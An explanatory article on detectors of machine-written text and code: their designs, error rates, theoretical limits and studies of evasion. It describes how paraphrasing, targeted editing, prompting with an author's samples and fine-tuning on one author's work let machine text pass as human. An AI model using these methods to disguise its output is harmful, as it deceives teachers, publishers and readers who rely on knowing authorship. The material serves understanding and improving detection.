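# How imitation of human writing and coding defeats AI-content detectors, and what keeping detectors up to date achieves

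## How detectors of machine-written text and code work

An AI-content detector is a program that judges whether a human or a machine wrote a given text or piece of code. The machine is almost always a large language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of human writing to predict the next word. Its output can read well and still differ statistically from what individual people write, and detectors use that difference. An evader (anyone who alters machine output so that a detector classes it as human) can reduce this difference by imitating human habits. Each new language model also writes somewhat differently from the last, so a detector can lose accuracy even when nobody is trying to evade it.

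Detectors of machine-written text predate ChatGPT. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) lists among the first efforts a classifier that OpenAI built to recognise the output of its early model GPT-2. OpenAI withdrew a later classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024). All three researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells one of the best-known commercial detectors, so their figures warrant the same caution as any vendor's.

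### Who relies on detectors

Universities use AI detectors to look for cheating. Turnitin, an anti-plagiarism product common in higher education, includes one. Half of the student work assessed by the company's tools showed at least some evidence of AI writing, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026). Publishers use Pangram to vet manuscripts, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). In the month that article appeared, the tool flagged almost all of a story that had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The story's author denies using AI. Readers also run their own checks. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) links the tool to the collapse of a lucrative book deal and the exposure of AI use at two major American newspapers. Others use detectors to estimate how common AI-generated text is. Pangram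 ran its detector over the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated. For code, *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) lists academic integrity, plagiarism and the security risks of unnoticed machine-written software as the main reasons to want a detector.

NeurIPS, a leading artificial intelligence conference, used the detector Pangram to screen submissions to its 2026 position paper track, which takes argumentative papers. The organisers required humans to substantially write the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. According to the conference's blog (NeurIPS, 2026), the track received 969 submissions. The chairs rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review and threatened to reject another 123 unless the writers provided evidence of their own work.

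Pangram cuts a document into windows, by default of 250 to 350 words, and computes the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and a paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. At the default setting, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. Because a short machine-written passage might cause a whole window to be flagged, the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They rejected 77 papers solely for scoring at least 90%. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% because of something else in the authors' record, such as a second rejected submission, and 22 that scored at least 50% because the authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing. The 123 requests for evidence went to papers scoring between 80% and 90%.

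As a control, the chairs ran the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that preceded ChatGPT, and none reached 50%. This control alone is weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of such papers would still flag none of the 159 about one time in five. A larger test supports the chairs. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the same version of Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it labelled one of them AI-generated. The NeurIPS chairs gave less attention to the opposite error, failing to flag AI-generated text. Of ten papers that they had ChatGPT generate, only seven reached 90% with the smaller windows, so the strictest rule would have missed three entirely AI-generated papers.

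ICLR uses detection tools only to pick out papers for humans to examine, according to the blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. In *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, Chopra (2026) reported that some American universities are turning away from the tools altogether. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience said a prospective client had emailed to tell her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, though she says she wrote every word herself.

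### Thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each item a score and label it machine-written if the score reaches a threshold, which whoever runs the detector can usually choose. The detection rate is the share of machine-written items that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written items that it wrongly flags. A threshold that lets the detector flag more items raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, since a program that flagged everything would detect 100% of machine-written items. To compare detectors, researchers often set each one's threshold so that it flags 1% of human-written items, then compare the detection rates.

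Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them machine-written. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 990 of the machine-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 8% of its flags are wrong. If students learn to disguise machine-written essays and the detection rate drops to 30%, the detector flags 300 of those essays and still flags 90 human ones, so 23% of its flags are wrong.

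An honest student's risk of being flagged is still one in a hundred, but a flagged essay is now nearly three times as likely to be an honest student's. A clean result also loses most of its value, because the machine-written share of unflagged essays rises from about 0.1% to 7%, not far below the 10% one could have assumed without running the detector.

The reliability of a flag depends as much on the proportion of machine-written essays as on the detector. If machines had written only 100 of the 10,000 essays, the detector at its best would catch 99 of them and also flag 99 human essays, so a flagged essay would be equally likely to be human or machine-written. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) recounts a simpler calculation that Washington State University made when it cancelled its detection contract. The university had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term and estimated almost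 1,500 false flags at a rate of 1%. That estimate is somewhat too high, since the 1% applies only to work that students wrote themselves. A third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the detector was the only evidence.

A false-positive rate is also an average over the human writers in the test. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Emi and Spero report no false flags from Pangram on the same 91 essays. The problem is evidently avoidable, but a detector with a low average rate can still have a high rate for a particular group of writers.

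A common measure that needs no threshold is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random machine item scores as more machine-like than a random human item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to using them against people. For example, a detector could score 98% of human texts below every machine text and the other 2% above every machine text. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of human texts would lie above all the machine texts, so it would detect none of them. Real detectors are rarely this extreme, but Hans and colleagues found that AUROC often has no correlation with the detection rate at false-positive rates below 1%.

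### Detectors that measure predictability

Text detectors come in two main designs. (Watermarking is a different approach, because it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, who must plant a statistical pattern in the text as the model produces it.)

Likelihood-based detectors measure how predictable the words of a text are to a language model. A model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. To generate text, the model's operator draws from those probabilities. To examine a finished text, a detector looks up the probability of the token that is actually there, and averages:

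$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it. The exponential of this average is the perplexity. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 10 if every token had a probability of one tenth. Machine text tends to have low perplexity. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model favours statistically likely words because it reproduces the collective habits of millions of writers, while an individual writes with a particular meaning and intention, which the most likely word often doesn't fit.

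Raw perplexity is still a poor detector because it is measured without the user's prompt. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. They had GPT-4 write a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The response is unremarkable given the prompt, but without it, "capybara" next to "astrophysics" is so improbable that the passage scores as human. Famous human documents can be mistaken for machine-written text. Emi and Spero note that perplexity-based detectors misclassify the Declaration of Independence because it is in the training data of most models, which can predict it almost word for word.

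Detectors can correct for an unusual subject by comparing the text with what a model would be expected to write in the same context. Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, divides the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are to a closely related model when both process the text. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so its effect on the ratio largely cancels out. The capybara passage has a ratio of 0.73, well below the 0.901 threshold under which Binoculars classes a text as machine-written.

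Fast-DetectGPT makes the comparison differently. Its predecessor, DetectGPT, produced about a hundred slightly reworded versions of a text and checked whether the original was more probable than the rewordings, as machine text tends to be. That took about a hundred runs of the model per text. Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text alone and considers, at each position, the other tokens that the model could have put there. Random draws of such alternatives have an average log-probability $\tilde{\mu}$ and a standard deviation $\tilde{\sigma}$, and the score is

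$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

The score measures how many standard deviations more probable the actual text is than a typical set of alternatives. It is usually around 0 for human texts and around 3 for machine texts, and the threshold goes in between. The shortcut made detection 340 times faster and raised the AUROC on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 from 0.72 to 0.93. Bao and colleagues report that the method caught 80% of ChatGPT's output at 1% false positives. *FIBER* (2026), a detector that combines several kinds of evidence, still uses the score as its primary signal.

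This design is attractive because it needs little or no labelled data. However, it needs a scoring model whose probabilities resemble those of the unknown generator, and it can fail badly on harder material. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite human-written scientific abstracts, then tested four freely available detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on the rewrites. At a false-positive rate of 1%, all four missed more than two thirds of every model's rewrites. This may be partly because a rewrite keeps the content of the human original, including its technical vocabulary.

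### Detectors that learn from labelled pairs

A trained classifier learns what machine text looks like from labeled examples. Its developers collect human texts from before language models came into wide use, have a model produce a counterpart to each, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes the use of these counterparts, known as synthetic mirrors, as standard practice.

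Each machine-written mirror matches its human original in topic and length, and often in style. If the human texts were restaurant reviews and the machine texts were essays, the network could score perfectly just by learning to tell reviews from essays. Emi and Spero also remove giveaways such as a chatbot's cheerful opening line, because the network would otherwise learn to detect only those. Their pool held about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier. Mirroring all of them was impractical, and most would have been too easy to teach the network anything, so they concentrated on human texts that an early version had wrongly flagged as machine-written.

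Training adjusts the network to reduce its average penalty over the labelled examples. The penalty for each example is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gave the correct label. A confident mistake therefore receives a much larger penalty than a hesitant one, about 4.6 when $q$ is 0.01 compared with about 0.9 when $q$ is 0.4. The network is often a language model with a new final layer. The detector that Masrour and colleagues trained has about 12 billion parameters and processes at most 512 tokens at a time, a limit they imposed so that it would rely on short-range features of the prose.

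Classifiers of this kind are nearly perfect at detecting undisguised text from familiar models. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a separate detector on each model's rewrites and tested it on further rewrites by the same model. The median detection rate was 99.9% at a 1% false positive rate, even though likelihood-based detectors did little better than guess in the same genre. But a classifier learns whatever features separate the human and machine text it was trained on, and those features may not separate text from other sources. Researchers call a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on a distribution shift.

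### What code detectors measure

Code gives a writer less freedom than prose because a program has to obey a formal grammar and run. But much of what a programmer types still comes from habit, and code detectors rely mainly on these habits.

Code detectors can use the names in a program as evidence. A variable can be called `n`, `numItems` or `number_of_items` without changing what the program does, and a detector can measure the average length of names, their variety and the convention for joining words. Detectors can also use comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a competition for code detectors, uses the ratio of comment lines to all lines and the share of comments that look like code. Other measurements describe layout, which covers indentation, blank lines and line length. *Droid* (2025) computed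 733 such statistics for each program and found that name length and comment density were strong indicators however finely it divided the categories of authorship.

Other features come from the syntax tree, the parsed structure of a program. A parser turns the line `total = price * count` into an assignment with two branches, the name `total` and a multiplication, which branches again into `price` and `count`. Loops inside conditions inside functions make a deep tree. A detector can count the nodes of each kind and measure the tree's depth, or feed the whole tree to a neural network, as some of the methods reviewed in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) do. Reformatting a file changes its layout but not its syntax tree.

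In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such simple measurements detect machine-written code. They trained classifiers on 500,000 programs and tested them on 100,000 from the same collection. A classifier built on hand-picked features reached an AUROC of 0.995, and one built on CodeBERT, a neural network that represents code as lists of numbers, reached 0.994. The most informative features were the average number of leading spaces and of leading tabs, the proportion of blank lines, and the estimated depth of the syntax tree. The first two measure indentation, which any editor can change with a keystroke.

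Those numbers also depend on the training and test programs being of the same kind. For their benchmark, Orel and colleagues trained detectors on short solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on both familiar and unfamiliar languages and domains. They measured performance by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines, for both human and machine code, how much of it the detector finds with how often that label is right. On familiar languages and familiar problems the detectors averaged 0.63. In unfamiliar languages the average fell to 0.42. In familiar languages but an unfamiliar domain, such as research code or general-purpose software, it fell to 0.20, worse than the roughly 0.46 that random guessing achieved on the whole test set.

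Variation in commenting partly explains the collapse. Research code often has long explanatory notes and contest solutions have hardly any, so a comment ratio that indicates machine-written code in one setting can be normal for human code in another. Syntax-tree features transferred worst, while word patterns that capture naming transferred better. Orel and colleagues also examined the programs that every detector misclassified, all of which were human-written. These programs had no boilerplate, wordy comments or odd names that might have suggested a machine, but they were unlike the human examples in the training set.

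## Why imitation can defeat a classifier

Machine text can pass as human in two ways. A model might write so much like people that its output has the same statistics as human writing, in which case no detector could tell the two apart, however well it was trained. Or the text might still be unlike anything people write, but one particular detector misclassifies it as human. In that case, training the detector better may help a great deal.

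### Matching human writing

Think of human writing as a lottery over all possible texts, in which a person produces text $x$ with probability $H(x)$, and of a model's output as another lottery with probabilities $M(x)$. Total variation distance measures how far the two differ. Take any set $S$ of texts and compare the chance that a machine's text falls in it with the chance that a human's does. The distance is the largest gap that any set can give:

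$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_S \, |M(S) - H(S)|$$

It is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

A detector with a fixed threshold amounts to such a set, namely the texts it flags. Its detection rate is $M(S)$ and its false-positive rate is $H(S)$, so the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. This limits balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of human texts that the detector correctly passes:

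$$\frac{M(S) + 1 - H(S)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{M(S) - H(S)}{2} \le \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

If the total variation distance between the probability distributions of human and machine text is 0.5, no detector can have a balanced accuracy above 75%. A detector that knew both distributions could reach this limit by flagging every text that a machine is more likely to write than a human is. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) points out that the remaining error is half the overlap between the two distributions, which no algorithm can remove.

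Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a matching limit on AUROC. The curve behind it plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate $x$. It can rise no higher than $x + \mathrm{TV}$, and no higher than 1, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + \mathrm{TV},\, 1)\, dx = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.5 this comes to 0.875.

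These are ceilings, and even the best possible detector can fall short of the AUROC ceiling. Suppose only three texts exist. Humans write A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, while a machine writes A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. The distance is 0.5. Flagging every C catches 60% of machine texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, which gives the maximum balanced accuracy of 75%, but the best possible AUROC is 0.825. The shortfall is much larger under a strict false-positive limit. To flag 1% of human texts, the detector would have to flag a random tenth of the Cs, and it would catch 6% of machine texts where the ceiling allows 51%. Sadasivan and colleagues note that catching 90% of machine text at 1% false positives requires a distance of at least 0.89, so even a modest overlap rules out the error rates that a university would want.

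The limit also applies when the human distribution represents one person or group instead of all humanity. If a model's output comes within 0.2 of a particular person's writing, any detector that catches 90% of the output must also flag at least 70% of that person's writing. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human prose, since a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language draw on different ones. A detector meant for everyone has to work for the people whose writing is closest to some model's output.

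Some researchers objected that for real models the distance is almost 1, whatever their style. A computer picks a model's words with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number (the seed) into a fixed sequence of choices. The model can therefore produce only the texts that some seed leads to, and a human would almost never write one of them. Sadasivan and colleagues accept this but reply that no detector could exploit it, because checking whether some seed leads to a given text would take too much computation. For any detector that runs in a reasonable time, their limit holds with a negligible correction.

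### Whether more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the impossibility argument considers one text at a time. Their motivating example is a social media account with many posts, all by a person or all by a bot. Suppose that 50% of machine posts and 40% of human posts have some trait, and that no other difference is larger. The distance between machine and human posts is then 0.1, and the best balanced accuracy on one post is 55%. But among 600 independent posts, a machine would produce about 300 with the trait and a human about 240, each with a standard deviation of about 12. A detector that labels an account as a bot when more than 270 of its posts have the trait would misclassify less than 1% of accounts of either kind.

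In general, if single samples are at distance $\delta$, the distance between collections of $n$ independent samples is at least

$$\mathrm{TV}_n \ge 1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

which approaches 1 exponentially fast. From this Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that $n \ge \frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{2}{1-\varepsilon}$ samples are enough for an AUROC of $\varepsilon$. For an AUROC of 0.95 at a distance of 0.1, that is about 370. The calculation assumes that an ideal detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, which the three-text example shows to be wrong. An ideal detector's AUROC is always at least $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, however, and using that figure instead raises the number to about 600 and leaves the argument standing.

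In their experiments, too, detection improved with length for every detector they tried. Paraphrasing cut performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect than shorter ones. A simple classifier based on word counts went from an AUROC of 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs from the same source. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage should have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else about the paired data may have contributed.

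The theory also assumes conditions that an essay doesn't meet. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that a lecturer can't ask a student for several essays on one assignment, that a bot's owner may write some of its posts, and that sentences in one document depend on each other. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent sentences, but only when the dependence is weak. With a distance of 0.1 per sentence and topics that run for five sentences, the dependence must be below about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger dependence removes the guarantee, though it doesn't make detection impossible. Extra text may also add no evidence. If a student has a model write the introduction and then writes ten pages unaided, those pages don't help show that a model wrote the introduction.

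Machine text is harder to detect when part of it is human-like. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) calculates that if a share $\alpha$ is human-like, the effective distance between machine and human text shrinks from $\delta$ to $(1-\alpha)\delta$. The amount of text needed for detection grows with the inverse square of this distance, so a detector needs four times as much text when half of the machine text is human-like.

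An editor who chooses replacements deliberately can remove the statistical difference between model and human text, not just dilute it. In a language of two words, for example, people might use the words 40% and 60% of the time while a model uses them equally. If the editor replaces a random fifth of the model's words, always with the second word, the frequencies become exactly 40% and 60%, and a longer text gives a detector no more evidence. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) proves that there is a sharp threshold for how much editing this takes whenever each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones and both sources can produce the same tokens in the same context. Let $r$ be the largest factor by which the model's probability for any token exceeds the human one, measured against the human writer for whom that factor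 is smallest. Editing that replaces at least a share $1 - 1/r$ of the tokens can make detection impossible at any length. Below that share, a suitable test's error rate approaches zero as the text grows.

Because $r$ is a worst case, a single phrase that the model favours 20 times as strongly as people do raises the necessary share to 95%. Perfectly disguising an endless text is therefore probably very hard, but an evader submitting a few hundred words needs only a close imitation.

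### Crossing one detector's boundary

An evader seldom needs to imitate human writing closely, because real detectors are far from ideal. Suppose a text has two measurable features, predictability and slang, which vary independently and are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Human texts centre on (0, 0) and plain machine texts on (3, 0), because they are more predictable but no slangier. A disguise makes the machine's wording as unpredictable as a human's but adds too much slang, so disguised texts centre on (0, 3). The detector's developers have seen only human and plain machine texts, and they flag any text with a predictability above 1.5.

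| Rule | Plain machine text flagged | Disguised text flagged | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability above 1.5 | 93% | 7% | 7% |
| Slang above 1.5 | 7% | 93% | 7% |
| Either above 1.5 | 94% | 94% | 13% |

The developers' rule flags disguised text exactly as often as human text. But plain and disguised text both have a total variation distance of 0.87 from human text, so the disguise hasn't brought the text any closer to human writing. The disguised text differs from human text in its use of slang, which the detector doesn't measure. A threshold on slang would catch it as reliably as the old threshold caught plain text.

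Covering both directions by flagging a text on either feature nearly doubles the false positives. The developers could bring the false positive rate back to 7% by raising both thresholds to 1.83, and the detector would then catch 88% of each kind of machine text instead of 93% of one. That is a small loss for covering a single disguise, but a detector with ten independent features, each with a threshold of 1.5, would flag half of all human texts.

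Schnell recounts that the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the English-test essays that commercial detectors so often flagged wrongly in 2023. The average share flagged fell from 61.3% to 11.6%, even though ChatGPT had now edited every essay. The edits had made the wording less predictable, and the detectors appeared to rely on predictability.

Detectors that average a score over all tokens have a related weakness, because a few extremely human-looking tokens can outweigh the evidence from all the others. Li and colleagues tried capping how much any one token can count towards a human verdict. When they replaced 20% of machine-written texts with human passages at random places and aimed for 5% false positives, the cap raised the detection rate of Binoculars, the ratio-based detector, by 27 percentage points. The texts were the same with and without the cap, so the original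 scoring rule had failed to use much of the evidence in them.

### Why training leaves the gap open

In the toy case, a good training procedure would discard the slang feature, even though it could have exposed the disguise. Among human and plain machine texts, slang is pure noise, and a rule that uses it adds one point of detection but six points of false positives.

A more general difficulty appears when the training data are easy to separate. If the two machine clusters are 10 units away instead of 3, the rules "predictability above 5" and "either feature above 5" each misclassify fewer than one in a million training examples. No amount of testing on similar data would show which rule is better, but on disguised text the "either feature" rule catches nearly everything, while the predictability rule misses nearly all of it.

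Ren and colleagues prove the point for classifiers in general. Their proof starts with a detector that perfectly separates human text from both plain and disguised machine text. Some disguised texts fall in a region that contains no human or plain machine text. If the detector is changed to label that region "human", it still makes no mistakes on the training data but misses those disguised texts. The proof assumes that the type of classifier can represent both versions, as large neural networks presumably can. This is an example of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, meaning that the data don't determine which of many equally good solutions training will produce. An evader who acts after the detector's release can look for the regions it gets wrong.

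Studies suggest that trained detectors learn something narrower than machine authorship. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) examined which features drove a detector's decisions and concluded that many detectors recognise particular collections of text, so their benchmark scores overstate their performance on other text. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) trained detectors on two standard language models and tested them on unfamiliar prompts, generators and datasets. Linguistic features partly explained how well the detectors transferred, but the features that mattered seemed to depend on the training set-up and test conditions.

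### How close machine text is to human text

The total variation bounds show what follows if machine text is close to human text, but not whether it is close. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their case for growing difficulty assumes that more advanced models produce text closer to human writing. Their evidence for this assumption is weak. In one experiment, larger neural networks more closely matched an artificial language of three-token sequences. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web text they imitated, but to make the distance measurable, the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups. Discarding that much detail can make the measured distance smaller than the true one but never larger, so a small measured distance is little evidence that the actual texts are close.

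*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that detection is transient because the goal of training is to make models write like humans. That conclusion seems premature, because developers want their models to be useful, and a useful model may well write differently from most people. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a model that helps people with moderate English to write better. Its text would be detectable partly because it is better than what those people write on their own.

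Measured detection rates are better evidence, because the bound also gives a minimum distance. If any detector catches a share $t$ of machine text and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human text, the distance must be at least $t - f$. Nakajima and Mizuno's trained detectors had near-perfect results on rewritten scientific abstracts, which put the typical distance at about 0.99. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on single sentences from such abstracts, using models that included the recent GPT-5.5. When the training and test sentences came from the same model, balanced accuracy was almost always above 89%, which implies a distance of at least 0.78 for one sentence. The detectors could also separate disguised text from human text once they had suitable examples. All these figures are for particular models, prompts and a single genre, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that machine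 prose is already indistinguishable from human prose.

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) measured closeness in another way, by representing texts as lists of numbers and averaging the cosine distances between them, which range from 0 to 2. In an ordinary collection, the average distance was 1.60 between human and machine texts, 0.47 between human texts, and 0.30 between machine texts. In a collection that included texts altered to evade detection, human and machine texts were only 0.79 apart, less than the 0.87 between human texts. The machine texts in this second collection were still tightly clustered, at 0.19 apart, but their cluster lay within the spread of human writing. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the alterations may not account for the whole change.

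## Writing in the style of a particular person

An evader can get past a detector without access to it by having a model imitate a real person. One way is to put samples of the person's writing in the prompt and ask for something new in the same style. The other is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the person's own work. Commercial detectors still catch most prompted imitations, but in the one small test of models fine-tuned on single authors, they missed almost all of the imitations.

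### Prompting with samples

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested how well three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) catch text from models prompted to imitate particular authors. Its human texts were 495 pre-ChatGPT passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known authors, divided equally among blogging, fiction and scientific writing. The researchers gave five passages by each author to three leading models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and had each model write a new piece in the same style, on a subject of its choosing. Each model also wrote a piece on the same topic from a basic prompt of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. Because the topics matched, a difference in subject can't explain a difference in detection between the two sets of 297 machine-written passages.

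| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Basic prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Imitation, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitation of fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitation of blogs, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitation of scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

No detector missed more than two of the 297 passages from basic prompts. Of the 297 imitations, Pangram missed 30, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53. GPTZero relies on how predictable the wording is and how much that varies, while the other two are trained classifiers, so a weakness of one design can't be the whole explanation. But no model in the test was given five passages of human prose without being asked to imitate them, so some of the effect may come from having any human prose in the prompt.

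Of the 30 passages Pangram missed, 25 were scientific writing, and 16 of those came from Gemini. Pangram therefore missed 48% of Gemini's 33 scientific passages. With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 65%. It was also the highest miss rate among the 27 combinations of detector, genre and model, so a repeat of the test would probably give a lower figure. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between Gemini and the other two models, because Pangram missed only five of GPT-5.5's 33 scientific passages and four of Claude's. GPTZero also did worst on Gemini's scientific writing, missing 36%. Originality.ai missed 39% of GPT-5.5's scientific passages and 27% of Gemini's, so no model was the best imitator for every detector.

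The totals also depend on how one counts the verdict "Mixed", which Pangram and GPTZero give to documents they classify as part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted it as a miss because none of the passages were mixed. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. The better choice depends on how the verdict is used. An editor who looks into any sign of AI would notice a "Mixed" verdict, but such a document might pass a strict cut-off like the 90% rule at NeurIPS.

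Epoch AI used the detector versions available in June 2026 and each detector's default verdict. The detectors' makers can change these without notice. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Pangram had been updated in May to version 3.3, which was better at catching long texts and text altered to seem human. The passages were all about 500 words long, so the results may not hold for a paragraph or a whole thesis. Using well-known authors may also have helped the models, which had probably been trained on much of their work, whereas a student's style would be less familiar.

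### Resembling an author and passing as human

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well older models than Epoch AI's could imitate 400 ordinary people who had written emails, news articles, forum posts or blogs. Each model wrote its own version of a real text from a summary, with either five samples of the author's writing or none. GPTZero classified at least 99% of the real texts as human. Without samples, it classified at most 2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts in any genre as human. With samples, the share rose to 54% for emails and about 20% for each of the other genres. Samples helped GPT-4o much less, and its share reached 17% for emails but stayed below 1% for the other genres. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is especially good at recognising OpenAI's models, in which case the differences between the two models reflect the detector as much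 as the quality of the imitations. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

They also ran the texts through authorship verification programs, which test whether two texts have the same author. These programs attributed 95% of GPT-4o's imitated news articles to the real journalist, yet GPTZero classified fewer than one in a thousand of them as human-written. A text can evidently resemble one author's work by some measures and still be recognisable as machine-written. However, the 95% is weak evidence that GPT-4o captured the journalists' style, because the programs also attributed to them 93% of the articles it wrote without samples, apparently because the summaries gave those articles the same content as the originals. For blogs, where style varies more, the programs attributed 19% of GPT-4o's imitations to the real author.

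Copying can make an imitation look better than it is. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six recent models imitate 100 product reviewers whose styles were unusually consistent. They represented each text's style as a list of numbers, and counted an imitation as successful if it was as close to the reviewer's real writing as two texts by one person usually are. Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it reused whole sentences and phrases from the reviewer's texts far more than human reviewers repeat themselves.

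The same thing may have happened in Epoch AI's test, which used the next version of that model. A sentence copied from a pre-ChatGPT paper is human writing, so a detector is right to pass it. Copying would also produce documents that are part human, for which "Mixed" is a reasonable verdict. In its write-up, Epoch AI doesn't mention checking the imitations for copied phrases, so this remains a guess.

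Describing a style to a model seems to be less effective than giving it samples. Claude has a feature that turns a user's writing into a custom style, and a blog post by Pangram found that the feature reduces the samples to about three sentences of instructions. The post's author made one style from his own blog and another from a well-known blogger's, and Pangram's detector still caught the text Claude wrote in them. This was a vendor's informal trial of two styles, but it fits the other evidence.

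### Fine-tuning on one author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared prompting with fine-tuning. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro write passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. The prompts included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. Pangram still identified 97% of the 150 passages as AI-written, and GPTZero identified 91%.

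The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors, all living. Each copy learned to reconstruct passages from summaries, then wrote one new excerpt from the outline of a passage excluded from its training data. Pangram flagged 3% of these excerpts and GPTZero flagged none. Neither detector flagged any of the excerpts that human writers produced for the study.

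With one excerpt per author, 3% means one excerpt out of 30, and the true detection rate could be as high as about 17%. The comparison is also inexact, because the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 20 more authors. These objections are minor given the drop from 97%. More seriously, the researchers counted an excerpt as detected only if its score reached 0.9, so a lower threshold might have caught more. The study first appeared before Pangram released version 3.3, which may do better.

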